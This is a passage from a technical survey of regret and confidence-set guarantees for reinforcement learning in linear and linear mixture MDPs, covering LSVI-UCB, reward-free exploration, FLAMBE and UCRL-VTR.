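where L is the limit on the length of w and B the limit on β. With ε = dH/t, the rounding error adds only a term of order d²H² to the squared radius. The d² term in log N has the same effect, up to logarithms, so the squared radius grows from order dH² to order d²H². The radius itself grows from H√d to Hd, and this is the extra factor of √d. (The argument looks circular, because β appears in the class that determines β. It enters only through a logarithm, so a large enough constant settles it.)

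The matrix that causes this growth appears in 𝒱 only because of the bonus. Without the bonus, the value functions have the form min{max_a φ(s,a)·w, H} and d parameters, so the same argument gives log N of order d and a radius of order H√d.

### Regret, and how later work removed the extra factor

Regret, the usual measure of a learning algorithm, is the gap between the optimal value and the value of the learner's policy, summed over all episodes. When the upper bounds hold, the regret of LSVI-UCB is at most twice the sum of the bonuses along the learner's path, plus random fluctuations of smaller order. At each step, the norms ‖φ‖ add up to at most about √(dK) over K episodes, because repeated visits in one direction shrink later norms in that direction. Summing over H steps and multiplying by β gives dH · H√(dK), which equals √(d³H³T) with T = HK. Jin and colleagues prove this rate up to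 logarithms, with no dependence on the number of states. The bound is proportional to the radius β, so an extra factor of √d in β increases the regret bound by the same factor.

*Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture Markov Decision Processes* gives a lower bound of order Hd√T, which leaves a gap of √(Hd). In *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Hu, Chen and Huang (2022) attribute the √H to a bonus sized as if every next value varied over the full range from 0 to H, and the √d to the cover. Their first proof that an algorithm closes the gap contained an error. In the corrected version, they credit two other groups with the first valid proofs.

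One of these is by He, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes*, who call their algorithm LSVI-UCB++. To remove the √d they split the estimated value function into two parts:

V_{k+1} = V*_{k+1} + (V_{k+1} − V*_{k+1}).

The optimal value function V* is unknown but does not depend on the data, so the fixed-function bound applies to it without a cover. The remainder depends on the data and still needs a cover, but it becomes small as learning proceeds, and so does its contribution, even with the extra factor. To remove the √H factor, the regression gives less weight to observations whose next value has a higher estimated variance. These variances add up to order H² over an episode, whereas assuming the worst case at every step would give H³.

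The algorithm sets each weight only once, so the variance estimate behind it has to remain valid in all later episodes. He and colleagues therefore take the minimum of each new value estimate and the previous one, which makes the estimates decrease over time. Each update adds a formula to this minimum, and log N grows in proportion to the number of formulas. To limit this number, they update only when the determinant of some Gram matrix has doubled, which happens about dH log K times. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation Under Adaptivity Constraints* (2021) had already shown that LSVI-UCB keeps its regret rate with about this many policy changes.

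The resulting bound is Hd√T + d⁷H⁸, up to logarithmic factors. The second term does not grow with T, but it is so large that for d = 20 and H = 10, ignoring constants, the new bound is smaller than the old one only after about 10²⁶ episodes. The result establishes how regret grows in the limit, but it does not indicate how much data a practical problem needs.

The worst-case rate can improve further only in logarithms and lower-order terms, and recent work has turned to easier problems. In *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Zhang, Zheng and Xue (2026) assume that every suboptimal action is worse than the best one by at least Δ. They prove that the expected regret of LSVI-UCB++ is at most d²H³/Δ + d⁶H⁵, up to logarithms, so it grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes. The best earlier rate for linear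 MDPs was d³H⁵/Δ. They also show that algorithms whose bonus keeps its ellipsoidal form throughout learning cannot improve on the leading term beyond logarithms. For arbitrary algorithms, their lower bound is dH³ log K/Δ, which leaves a gap of a factor of d.

These rates don't measure how accurate the estimates are across the whole state space. Regret can stop growing while the estimates remain poor in states the learner no longer visits.

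### Which functions the bound covers

The value-level guarantee behind LSVI-UCB is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|φ(s,a)·ŵ_V − [PV](s,a)| ≤ β‖φ(s,a)‖, with β of order dH,

for every V in 𝒱, every state-action pair, every step and every episode simultaneously. The class 𝒱 contains the capped maxima of linear functions, with or without a bonus term, for the given features and within the stated limits on the parameters. With one-hot features this includes every function between 0 and H, because w can assign any value to any state. The guarantee then also bounds the total variation distance. With 20 features on a million states, 𝒱 is a very small part of the space of functions, and the indicator of an arbitrary set of states does not usually belong to it.

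The fixed-function bound still applies to functions outside 𝒱. An analyst who lists m functions before seeing the data can bound all of them by replacing log(1/δ) with log(m/δ), and a list of a thousand adds only about 7 to the logarithm. These bounds do not cover an arbitrary function chosen afterwards. Jin and colleagues note that when the measures have infinitely many degrees of freedom, no algorithm can establish from finitely many samples that the estimated and true kernels are close in total variation. Their proof requires [PV](s,a) to be linear in φ(s,a) only for V in 𝒱, and it does not constrain the kernel's effect on other functions. The bounds do implicitly define a set of kernels, and Neu and Pike-Burke use such a set to give a model-based account of algorithms of this kind.

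LSVI-UCB++ has a sharper radius, but the radius holds for fewer value functions. Its proof relies on V being close to V*, so the bound applies to the value functions that the algorithm computes. The value function for another policy or reward may be far from V*, in which case the √d saving disappears.

All of this assumes that the transition kernel is exactly linear in the features. Jin and colleagues also analyse kernels that are within ζ of a linear MDP in total variation at every state-action pair. The radius then needs an additional term of order ζH√(dt), which grows with the number of episodes. Even in a direction that every episode visits, the norm is about 1/√t, so the bonus never falls below order ζH√d, however much data is collected. Setting the radius also requires a known bound on ζ.

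### Reward-free exploration

Data that LSVI-UCB collects for one reward may be of little use for another, because the learner goes where the first reward is high. In reward-free exploration, the learner first gathers data without seeing any reward. It is then given a reward function and must compute a good policy from the data it already has. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2020) gives an algorithm for linear MDPs that works for every reward of the form r(s,a) = φ(s,a)·η, with values between 0 and 1 and the norm of η at most √d. The features determine this family of rewards, so it is fixed before any data are collected.

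During exploration, the algorithm runs LSVI-UCB with its own uncertainty, the bonus divided by H, as the reward. This leads the learner to state-action pairs that the data describe poorly. During planning, the algorithm runs the backward regressions once with the named reward. This requires no new covering argument, because φ·w + φ·η = φ·(w + η) is linear in the same features. The value functions for all rewards in the family therefore have the same form as those in 𝒱, so one event of probability 1 − δ covers them all.

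The rest of the proof shows that the planned policy falls short of the optimal one by at most the expected sum of bonuses along its path. For any policy, that sum is at most H times the best achievable exploration reward, which is at most about √(d³H⁴/K) after K exploration episodes. Setting H√(d³H⁴/K) equal to ε gives K of order d³H⁶/ε². After that many episodes, the learner can find an ε-optimal policy for any number of rewards in the family. The guarantee concerns values from the initial state distribution. A state that no policy is likely to reach can keep a large bonus because it contributes little to the expected sum.

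*Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reduces the leading term to d²H⁵/ε². Its algorithm groups the feature vectors at each step by how easily any policy can reach them, and collects less data for groups that are harder to reach. It gathers the data for each step separately, and its planning stage uses a radius of order H√d instead of Hd. The bound also has a term of order d^{9/2}H⁶/ε, so it is smaller than Wang and colleagues' bound only when ε is below about d^{−3/2}, which is roughly 0.01 for d = 20.

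Wagenmaker and colleagues also prove that some linear MDPs require d²H²/ε² episodes even if the learner knows the reward from the start. In terms of d, preparing for the whole family of rewards is therefore no harder in the worst case than preparing for a single one. In tabular MDPs it is harder, since reward-free learning needs a number of episodes proportional to S²A, while learning for one known reward needs a number proportional to SA. The two results are compatible because tabular MDPs are the special case of linear MDPs with one-hot features and d = SA, where the general rate of d² becomes S²A², which is larger than both tabular rates.

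Linear transitions are essential here. Wang and colleagues construct deterministic MDPs in which the optimal action values are linear in known features but the transitions are not. Any reward-free algorithm then needs a number of episodes exponential in H, because it has to find one state-action pair among the roughly 2^H pairs of a binary tree with no reward to guide the search.

The family also excludes many rewards that matter for safety. A reward of 1 for being in an unsafe set U belongs to it only if the indicator of U is linear in φ. An analyst who knows U beforehand can ensure this by adding the indicator to φ as a coordinate with measure zero. The kernel stays the same, and apart from a constant rescaling, the only other change is that d increases by one. If someone proposes U only after exploration, the analyst would be choosing the coordinate after collecting the data, and the guarantee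 would not cover it.

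## The set of models that linear MDP bounds imply

Neu and Pike-Burke show that linear MDPs support confidence sets over transition models as well as value estimates. LSVI-UCB estimates values without building a transition kernel, but its regressions imply one. The bounds on the regression errors define a set of complete kernels around this implied kernel, and the set contains the true kernel with probability at least 1 − δ. How much an analyst can learn from the set depends on the test functions that define it.

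### The reference model

The kernel at the centre of the set is the reference model

P̂(s'|s,a) = φ(s,a)·μ̂(s'), where μ̂(s') = Λ⁻¹ Σ φ_i 1[s'_i = s'].

The bracket is 1 if the i-th recorded transition ended in s' and 0 otherwise, so this is a ridge regression for each next state, with the indicator of that state as the target. Multiplying by V(s') and summing over next states gives

Σ μ̂(s')V(s') = Λ⁻¹ Σ φ_i V(s'_i) = ŵ_V,

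which is the weight vector from the previous section. The single kernel P̂ therefore reproduces the regression estimates for every function V at once. It places weight φ(s,a)ᵀΛ⁻¹φ_i on the i-th observed next state and no weight on states outside the record. With one-hot features these weights are nearly the observed frequencies. With other features some weights can be negative, but here P̂ only has to serve as the centre of a set.

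### A constraint at each state and action

The first of Neu and Pike-Burke's two sets restricts each state-action pair separately. It allows every probability distribution P̃(·|s,a) that satisfies

[P̃V](s,a) − [P̂V](s,a) ≤ β‖φ(s,a)‖ for all V in 𝒱,

where 𝒱 is the class of value functions that LSVI-UCB can produce and β is of order dH. The covering argument for LSVI-UCB shows that the true kernel meets all these constraints together with probability at least 1 − δ. The set is therefore a model-level confidence set by definition. The constraint limits the error in one direction only, which is all that an optimistic learner needs. The underlying theorem bounds the size of the error, so one can add the opposite constraint at no cost.

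This set is rectangular and larger than the linear MDP assumption requires. The distributions at different state-action pairs need not share the same d measures, so the set includes kernels that no linear MDP with these features could produce.

### From the most favourable model to a bonus

A learner could use the set directly by searching for the kernel P̃ in it and the policy that together give the highest expected total reward. Let the occupancy measure q_k(s,a) be the probability of being in state s and taking action a at step k. The occupancy of s' at the next step is the sum of q_k(s,a)P̃(s'|s,a) over all pairs (s,a). Each term is a product of two unknowns, so the problem is not convex in this form.

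Neu and Pike-Burke remove the product by treating J_k(s,a,s') = q_k(s,a)P̃(s'|s,a), the probability of the whole transition, as the unknown. Multiplying the constraint on P̃ by q_k(s,a) turns it into

Σ J_k(s,a,s')V(s') − q_k(s,a)[P̂V](s,a) ≤ q_k(s,a)β‖φ(s,a)‖,

which is linear in J and q for each V. The problem is now convex, and its dual, a minimisation over value functions, has the same optimum. The solution of the dual satisfies

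V_k(s) = max_a {r(s,a) + [P̂V_{k+1}](s,a) + b_k(s,a)},

where b_k(s,a) is the most that any allowed distribution at (s,a) can add to the expectation of V_{k+1}. One can solve this backwards from the last step, because the set is rectangular and each b_k(s,a) is a separate problem.

If V_{k+1} belongs to 𝒱, the constraint limits b_k(s,a) to β‖φ(s,a)‖. Using this limit in place of b_k keeps the value functions in 𝒱 and gives LSVI-UCB. The limit can exceed the exact bonus b_k. Suppose V_{k+1} lies between 0 and 1, its estimated expectation is 0.9, and the limit is 0.3. No probability distribution can raise the expectation by more than 0.1, but LSVI-UCB adds 0.3 and then caps the total to keep it in range.

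Neu and Pike-Burke fit separate measures for each action, so their regret bound differs from that of Jin and colleagues only by a factor equal to the number of actions. Their proof is cleaner because it uses probability theory only to show that the set contains the true kernel, and the rest is algebra.

### A constraint on the whole matrix of measures

The second set restricts the measures themselves. Write μ̃V for Σ μ̃(s')V(s'). The set contains every matrix of measures μ̃ with

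‖(μ̃ − μ̂)V‖_Λ ≤ ε for all V in 𝒱.

One matrix now determines the kernel at every state and action, so the set is not rectangular.

Neu and Pike-Burke find the most favourable model in this set by replacing the vector (μ̃ − μ̂)V at each step with a free vector B satisfying ‖B‖_Λ ≤ ε. The bonus becomes φ(s,a)·B, which is linear in the features, so the value functions have no square-root term and the smaller radius of order H√d is enough. The regret falls to order d√(H³T) for a fixed number of actions, a factor of √d better than LSVI-UCB. The algorithm is essentially ELEANOR, which Zanette and colleagues had proposed shortly before from a value-based analysis.

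This set is harder to optimise over because the best achievable reward is a convex function of B, and maximising a convex function over an ellipsoid is computationally intractable in general. Suppose B has one entry b between −1 and 1, and two actions have features 1 and −1. Their bonuses are b and −b, so the better action gains |b|, which is largest at both ends of the interval and smallest at 0. With many entries and many decisions, there can be far too many local maxima to compare. No single b maximises both bonuses, but the first set avoids this conflict by giving both actions a bonus of 1 at the same time. For a fixed policy, the reward is linear in B and its maximum over the ellipsoid has a simple formula, so the difficulty comes from choosing the policy and B together.

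### Learning over long horizons without a point estimate

In *Horizon-Free Regret for Linear Markov Decision Processes*, Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2024) also constrain the matrix of measures, but without a reference model. They assume that the kernel is the same at every step and that the total reward in an episode is at most 1. Over K episodes, their algorithm's regret is at most of order d^5.5 √K + d^6.5, with the horizon appearing only in logarithmic factors.

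Earlier methods with this property, for tabular and linear mixture MDPs, estimate the kernel and compute all the value functions from it, so their regret depends on the number of parameters in the kernel. That number is d for a linear mixture MDP, but it grows with the number of states for a linear MDP. Zhang and colleagues therefore avoid estimating the kernel. They fix a finite net of value functions v in advance and run a weighted regression for each one. Their confidence set over models contains every matrix μ̃ whose predictions φ·μ̃v agree with all the regressions to within their error bounds. Before each episode, the learner chooses the kernel from this set, the reward parameters and the policy that together give the highest expected reward.

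The weights in each regression depend on the variance of v at the next state, so each v has its own Gram matrix. The usual argument that the bonuses add up slowly relies on a single matrix, so it fails when the value function changes from step to step. To fix this, Zhang and colleagues show that with m steps left, the optimal value function changes by at most about 2d/m from one step to the next. They then divide the episode into its first half, the next quarter, the next eighth and so on. Within each segment, the value functions are similar enough to share a matrix in the proof.

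This algorithm is impossible to run in practice because the net contains about 10⁴²⁵ functions when d = 20, H = 100 and K = 1,000. Its regret bound, of order d^5.5 √K, also grows quickly with d. When the reward per step is at most 1/H, other algorithms have regret of order d√(HK), which is larger only if H exceeds d⁹, or about 5 × 10¹¹ for d = 20.

### Why total variation does not work as the distance

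Sets based on total variation need no test functions and are common for tabular MDPs. UCRL2, a standard tabular algorithm, allows every distribution whose L1 distance from the observed frequencies is at most order √(S/N), where S is the number of states and N is the number of visits to the state-action pair. Neu and Pike-Burke point out that the √S factor makes such a set trivially large when S is large.

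Estimating a transition distribution in total variation can take far more samples than estimating the mean of one fixed function. In the simplest linear MDP, the only feature is φ = 1, so the next state always comes from the same distribution. Suppose that distribution is uniform over 10,000 states. After 100 samples, the empirical distribution puts all its probability on at most 100 states, whose total true probability is at most 0.01, so its total variation distance from the true distribution is at least 0.99. But for one function chosen in advance, with values between 0 and 1, the sample mean is within 0.14 of the true mean with 95% confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality. Reducing that margin to 0.1 takes 185 samples, regardless of the number of states. A total variation distance of 0.1 takes about 160,000 samples with 10,000 states and about 16 million with a million states.

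A better estimator would not solve this problem. Suppose the next state is uniform over some 5,000 of the 10,000 states, and the analyst does not know which. After 100 samples, each unseen state has about a 50% chance of being one of the 5,000. Any estimate then has a total variation error of at least 0.49, averaged over the possible choices of the 5,000.

### What the set leaves free

Each function V in 𝒱 is a capped maximum over actions of an expression that depends on s only through φ(s,a), so V takes the same value at any two states that have the same features under every action. Moving next-state probability from one of these states to the other changes none of the expectations in the constraints, so the resulting kernel is in the set whenever the original one is.

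In the example with φ = 1, all 10,000 states have the same feature and 𝒱 contains only constants, so Neu and Pike-Burke's set contains every distribution over the states. This is harmless for learning, since a reward that is linear in φ is also constant and there is nothing to gain from knowing where the process goes. But it matters for safety if, for example, two web pages have the same mix of topics and one of them is a phishing page. The set contains kernels that assign all of the pair's combined probability to the phishing page, and others that assign it none. Adding the page's indicator to the features would fix this, but only if the analyst knew about the page beforehand.

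More generally, the set permits any change to the measures that keeps the kernel valid and changes the integrals of the test functions by no more than the error bound allows. If two states have nearly equal features, each function in 𝒱 takes similar values at both, so the constraints allow large amounts of probability to move between them.

The constraints still limit the expectations of some functions outside 𝒱, because probabilities cannot be negative. If V is in 𝒱, is nonnegative everywhere and is at least 1 on a set U, then the probability of U is at most the expectation of V. For example, if U is the set of pages with at least 90% politics, V(s) can be the politics share of page s divided by 0.9, which is linear in the features although the indicator of U is not. If the estimated expectation of V is 0.20 and the error bound is 0.05, every kernel in the confidence set gives U a probability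 of at most 0.25. This is a one-step version of the barrier argument, and the bound holds even if someone chooses U after seeing the data, because the constraints cover all of 𝒱.

### Candidate measures and maximum likelihood

Total variation bounds become possible when the analyst can restrict the measures in advance. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2020), in *FLAMBE*, study linear MDPs whose features are unknown too, which they call low-rank MDPs. The learner has a finite class Φ of candidate feature maps and a finite class Υ of candidate measures, and the truth must belong to both. From n transitions, maximum likelihood selects the pair that maximises

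Σ log(φ(s_i,a_i)·μ(s'_i)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the squared total variation error, averaged over the training distribution of state-action pairs, is then at most 2 log(|Φ||Υ|/δ)/n, which does not explicitly depend on the number of states.

In the example with φ = 1, suppose Υ contains a million candidate distributions, one of which is correct. With δ = 0.05, the bound on the total variation distance is 0.58 after 100 samples and 0.058 after 10,000. If Υ instead contains every uniform distribution over 5,000 of the 10,000 states, the bound again depends on the number of states, because the size of this class does. Here log|Υ| is about 6,900, and the bound reaches 0.1 only after about 1.4 million samples.

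FLAMBE, short for "feature learning and model-based exploration", extends the error bound from the training data to every policy. It alternates between fitting a model and using that model to plan a policy that reaches feature directions the data do not yet cover. For all policies at once, the final model's total variation error at each step is at most ε, averaged over the states and actions that the policy visits in the true system. The model's error in the probability of reaching an unsafe set within H steps from the initial state is therefore at most Hε for any policy and any unsafe set. The model can still have large errors at states that no policy is likely to reach.

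Agarwal and colleagues prove that their algorithm needs at most on the order of H²²A⁹d⁷ log(|Φ||Υ|/δ)/ε¹⁰ trajectories, where A is the number of actions. For H = 10, A = 2, d = 20 and ε = 0.1, this is about 10⁴⁴ without the logarithmic factor. If the features are probabilities of latent variables that generate the next state, the bound falls to order H¹¹A⁵d⁵ log(|Φ||Υ|/δ)/ε³, where d is now the number of latent variables. This is about 10²² for the same values, again without the logarithmic factor. These are upper bounds, and the algorithm may need far less data in practice.

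The two candidate classes, one for features and one for measures, solve different problems. Agarwal and colleagues prove that when the features are unknown and unrestricted, finding a good policy can take a number of trajectories proportional to the number of states, even at rank 2 and horizon 2. Each state in their construction has one good action, and the features encode which one it is. With known features, LSVI-UCB finds good policies without any restriction on the measures. Finding a good policy therefore doesn't require a class of candidate measures, although a total variation bound does.

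A bilinear MDP restricts the measures through known functions ψ instead of a finite list. Lin and colleagues estimate its unknown matrix M by ridge regression, with an error of at most √β in the norm that weights the rows by Λ, where β is of order d. They also assume that the length of Σ ψ(s')V(s') is at most C_ψ for every V with values between −1 and 1. Together, these bound the error in [PV](s,a) by C_ψ√β‖φ(s,a)‖ for all such V at once, which is a total variation bound. If ψ consists of 20 probability densities, C_ψ is at most √20, or about 4.5. If ψ has one coordinate for each of 10,000 states, C_ψ is 100, the same √S as before.

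### A sparse estimate of the measures

Lin and colleagues also study linear MDPs with unrestricted measures. Their transition estimate has the same formula as the reference model, except that it pools the transitions from all steps and actions. The estimate μ̂(s') is zero for every state that has never appeared as a next state, so after k trajectories of H steps, at most kH columns of μ̂ are nonzero, and the algorithm stores only those.

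This estimate has an error bound without test functions. With high probability,

‖Λ^{1/2}(μ̂ − μ)‖_F ≤ √β,

where the Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of squared entries and β is of order d, regardless of the number of states. The bound does not grow with S because the noise in each observation, the indicator vector of the next state minus its mean, has length at most 2. The matrices that satisfy this inequality form a model-level confidence set of a third kind.

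The bound limits the sum of squared errors, which can be small even when many small errors add up to a large total. In the example with φ = 1, the Euclidean distance between the empirical and true distributions is about 0.1, while the total variation distance is 0.99. For a set U of m states, the error in the probability of U is at most √m times the Euclidean distance, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. After 100 samples, this limit is 0.1 for a single state and 1 for a set of 100 states, which is uninformative because no error in a probability can exceed 1. After a million samples, it is 0.01 for any set of 100 states, even one chosen after seeing the data.

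Lin and colleagues use the estimate to optimise objectives that are concave functions of the occupancy measure, such as its entropy or its negative squared distance from an expert's. No fixed reward function can represent these objectives in general, so the learner has to estimate the occupancy measure itself. After the first step, it has the form

q_h(s,a) = π_h(a|s) ω_{h−1}·μ(s),

where π_h(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and ω_{h−1} is the expected feature vector one step earlier. The vector ω_{h−1} has only d entries, and a series of backward regressions estimates it from trajectories that earlier policies collected. The algorithm then replaces μ(s) by μ̂(s) and clips the result to lie between 0 and 1.

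The guarantee assumes finitely many states and actions and a known initial distribution. The objective must be Lipschitz and smooth, with constants G and L, and its derivative with respect to q_h(s,a) may depend only on that entry of the occupancy measure. The last condition avoids the total variation problem. In the example with 10,000 states, the estimate is zero at at least 9,900 of them. Each of these entries is wrong by only 0.0001, but the errors add up to at least 0.99. If each derivative depends on a single entry, the proof needs only the largest error, not the sum.

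Two further assumptions concern the policies. They must belong to a class that a finite list can approximate, with the logarithm of the list's length proportional to a dimension d_Π. After each update the algorithm projects the new policy back into this class, and the projection may cost at most ε_proj per iteration. Under these assumptions, a number of trajectories of order

H⁴(G² d(d² + d_Π) + L² d⁶(d² + d_Π))/ε²

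is enough, up to logarithms, to find a mixture of policies whose shortfall from the optimum is of order ε + ε_proj. More data reduce ε but not ε_proj, which depends on how well the policy class can represent the updates. Lin and colleagues show how to control it for log-linear policies with sufficiently expressive features.

The condition on the derivatives can be relaxed to let each derivative depend on up to m entries of the occupancy measure. The results then hold with L multiplied by m. A smooth penalty on the total probability of being in an unsafe set satisfies the relaxed condition, with m equal to the number of state-action pairs in the set. When L dominates, the number of trajectories grows with m².

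## Linear mixture MDPs: an ellipsoid of complete models

In a linear mixture MDP, a regression on the values of observed next states estimates the weights θ, which determine the whole kernel, so a confidence ellipsoid for θ is a set of complete models. In a linear MDP, regression on the same targets estimates only a vector w_V that is specific to the function V.

### The vector of expected next values

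For a value function V, let φ_V(s,a) be the vector whose i-th entry is [P_iV](s,a), the expected next value under base model i. Then

[PV](s,a) = Σ θ_i [P_iV](s,a) = θ·φ_V(s,a).

The analyst knows the base models and V, so φ_V(s,a) can be computed without data. The regression input changes with V and the unknown vector stays the same, whereas in a linear MDP the input is fixed and the unknown vector depends on V.

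In the ring example, the process stays where it is with probability θ_1 and moves to the next state with probability θ_2, so φ_V(s) = (V(s), V(s+1)). Suppose V is 1 at one marked state m and 0 elsewhere. Then φ_V is (1,0) at m, (0,1) at the state just before it and (0,0) everywhere else. Suppose also that the data contain 100 transitions from m, of which 32 stay there, and 100 from the state before it, of which 70 move to m. Ridge regression with λ = 1 gives θ̂ = (32/101, 70/101), or about (0.32, 0.69). These two numbers determine the estimated transition probabilities at every state of the ring, including states the process has never visited.

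### UCRL-VTR step by step

Ayoub and colleagues build a learning algorithm on this regression and call it UCRL-VTR, for upper-confidence reinforcement learning with value-targeted regression. The rewards are known and lie between 0 and 1, and the learner starts with the set of all models in the family. In each episode it does the following:

1. It finds the model in the current set with the highest optimal value at the initial state, and computes that model's optimal value functions V_h backwards from the last step.
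2. It plays the episode, always choosing the action that is best under this model.
3. For each transition from (s,a) to s' at step h, it stores the input φ_V(s,a) and the target V(s'), both with V = V_{h+1}.
4. After the episode, it fits θ to all the stored pairs by least squares and forms a new set around the estimate.

The new set contains every model whose predictions at the stored inputs are close to those of the fitted model, in total squared difference. In a linear mixture, two models' predictions at an input x differ by (θ − θ̂)·x, so this condition defines an ellipsoid. With a ridge penalty it becomes

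‖θ − θ̂‖_Λ ≤ β, where Λ = λI + Σ x_i x_iᵀ.

For their experiments, Ayoub and colleagues use the radius

β = B√λ + (H/2)√(2 log(1/δ) + log(det Λ/λᵈ)),

where B is a known bound on the length of θ. The factor H/2 reflects targets that lie between 0 and H. The last logarithm grows like d log t with the number t of observations, so β is of order H√d.

On the ring, the targets lie between 0 and 1, so 1 replaces H. With δ = 0.05 and B = 1, β is about 2.95. Both diagonal entries of Λ are 101, so the ellipsoid is a disc of radius 2.95/√101, or about 0.29. Weights must sum to one to give a valid kernel, and the estimate's weights do not. The valid kernels in the disc have θ_1 between about 0.10 and 0.52.

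If the base models are transition kernels, the total variation distance between P_θ(·|s,a) and P_θ'(·|s,a) is at most ½ Σ |θ_i − θ'_i|. A small ellipsoid therefore limits this distance at all state-action pairs at once. Any two valid kernels in the ring's disc are within 0.42 of each other at every state, however many states the ring has.

### Why the proof needs no cover of value functions

UCRL-VTR computes the regression target for each observation from episode k with the value function V it had before that episode, and never recomputes it. Given the past, V is fixed before the next state s' is drawn, so the noise V(s') − θ·φ_V(s,a) has mean zero. Observations from different episodes use different value functions, but one regression can combine them because they all share the unknown θ. The confidence theorem for ridge regression allows inputs that depend on the past, so it applies directly.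 Zhang and Sinclair state the general condition that V may depend on everything observed before step h of episode k, as long as it stays fixed while the next state is drawn. By contrast, the proof for LSVI-UCB needs a cover because that algorithm recomputes its targets before each episode, using a V that already depends on the recorded next states.

If the ellipsoid contains the true θ, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

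|θ̂·φ_V(s,a) − [PV](s,a)| ≤ β‖φ_V(s,a)‖, with the norm taken in Λ⁻¹,

for every function V and every state-action pair. This step involves no further probability, so V can be a function that someone picks after studying the data. The bound may still be wide for a V whose φ_V points in a direction that the stored inputs rarely cover.

The radius is of order H√d, compared with Hd for LSVI-UCB, although d counts known models here and unknown measures in a linear MDP. Ayoub and colleagues also prove a theorem for families that are not linear in their parameters, and that proof does use a cover, but of the models rather than the value functions. For d weights, the logarithm of the cover's size is only of order d, so the squared radius is of order H²d and the radius is again of order H√d.

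### Planning with one θ or with many

Step 1 of UCRL-VTR requires a single θ for the whole episode, and Ayoub and colleagues point out that this optimisation is computationally intractable in general. Even for a fixed policy, the value is a polynomial in θ whose degree can be as high as the number of transitions. Suppose the process on the ring starts just before m and earns a reward of 1 if it is at m two steps later. To earn the reward, it has to move once and stay once, in either order. The probability of this is 2θ_1(1 − θ_1), which reaches its maximum of 0.5 in the middle of the range, at θ_1 = ½. With many weights and a long horizon, such a polynomial can have many local maxima, and the best policy also changes with θ.

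Extended value iteration avoids the problem by choosing θ separately at each state, action and step:

Q_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + max_θ θ·φ_V(s,a), with V = V_{h+1} and V_h(s) = max_a Q_h(s,a).

Each maximum is of a linear function over a convex set, so it is easy to compute. For the ellipsoid alone, the maximum is θ̂·φ_V(s,a) + β‖φ_V(s,a)‖, an estimate plus a bonus. Ayoub and colleagues use this formula in their experiments. Zhou and colleagues first intersect the ellipsoid with the set of all θ that give valid probabilities everywhere, which is also convex. The intersection keeps the computed values within their possible range.

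Choosing θ separately replaces the set of kernels with a larger, rectangular one. On the ring, with θ_1 between 0.10 and 0.52, the largest probability of being at m after two steps rises from 0.5 to 0.72. Under the kernel that achieves 0.72, the process stays where it is with probability 0.52 on the first step. On the second step, it stays with probability 0.52 if it is at m and 0.10 if it is still just before m. No single θ produces this kernel. The regret proof needs the computed values to be upper bounds on the true optimal values, and they still are, because the true θ remains an option at every step.

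Zhou and colleagues study discounted MDPs, which have no horizon and weight a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ. Since there is no last step to work backward from, their algorithm plans by repeating the update log(T/(1 − γ))/(1 − γ) times, or about 160 times for γ = 0.9 and T = 10⁶ steps. It replans only when the determinant of Λ has doubled, so the number of replans grows linearly with d, up to logarithmic factors.

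*Near-Optimal Dynamic Regret for Adversarial Linear Mixture MDPs* (Li, Zhao and Zhou, 2024) uses the rectangular set for a harder problem, in which the reward function can change arbitrarily between episodes. The learner optimises directly over occupancy measures, allowing every kernel whose distribution at each state, action and step comes from some θ in the ellipsoid. These occupancy measures have an entry for each triple (s,a,s') at each step, so the computation grows with the number of states. The regret depends only logarithmically on that number, because the proof compares values without bounding the error in each entry of the occupancy measures.

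### Regret and variance weighting

As with LSVI-UCB, the regret bound is β times the sum of the norms ‖φ_V(s,a)‖ along the learner's path, up to constants and smaller terms. If one θ governs every step, a single regression uses all T = HK inputs, and the norms add up to about √(dT). Multiplying by β, which is of order H√d, gives dH√T, or d√(H³K). This is the rate in Ayoub and colleagues' corollary for linear mixtures. If each step has its own θ, there are H regressions with K inputs each, the norms add up to H√(dK), and the rate is d√(H³T). Ayoub and colleagues quote this larger rate in their summary, and later papers cite it as dH²√K. The larger rate is still smaller than LSVI-UCB's rate of √(d³H³T) by a factor of √d.

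Ayoub and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order √(HdT), using a known hard tabular MDP with two states and d/4 actions, which is a linear mixture of dimension S²A = d. This bound is a factor of H√d below the larger rate. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture Markov Decision Processes* closes the gap when each step has a separate θ. It raises the lower bound to dH√T and gives a modified algorithm, UCRL-VTR+, that achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors.

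As in LSVI-UCB++, the improvement comes from weighting observations by the variance of the next value. If the regression noise is at most R in size and has standard deviation σ, a Bernstein-type inequality replaces the R√d term in the radius with σ√d + R. For R = 10, σ = 1 and d = 20, this reduces the term from about 45 to about 14.

To use this, the learner has to know the variance at each observation. Linear mixtures make it easy to estimate, because it is a function of the same θ:

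[PV²](s,a) − ([PV](s,a))² = θ·φ_{V²}(s,a) − (θ·φ_V(s,a))².

Li and colleagues write out the procedure, in which a second regression, with inputs φ_{V²} and targets V(s')², estimates the first term. The algorithm adds a margin for estimation error to the estimated variance and raises the result to at least H²/d. It then divides each squared error in the main regression by this number. The floor of H²/d ensures that the noise, divided by its estimated standard deviation, is at most √d. Both terms of the Bernstein bound, and therefore the radius of the new ellipsoid, are then of order √d. The factor H now enters through the weights in the Gram matrix, where it has its full effect only for observations with high variance. The regret bound has a second term of order √(dH⁴K), which is negligible only if d is at least H.

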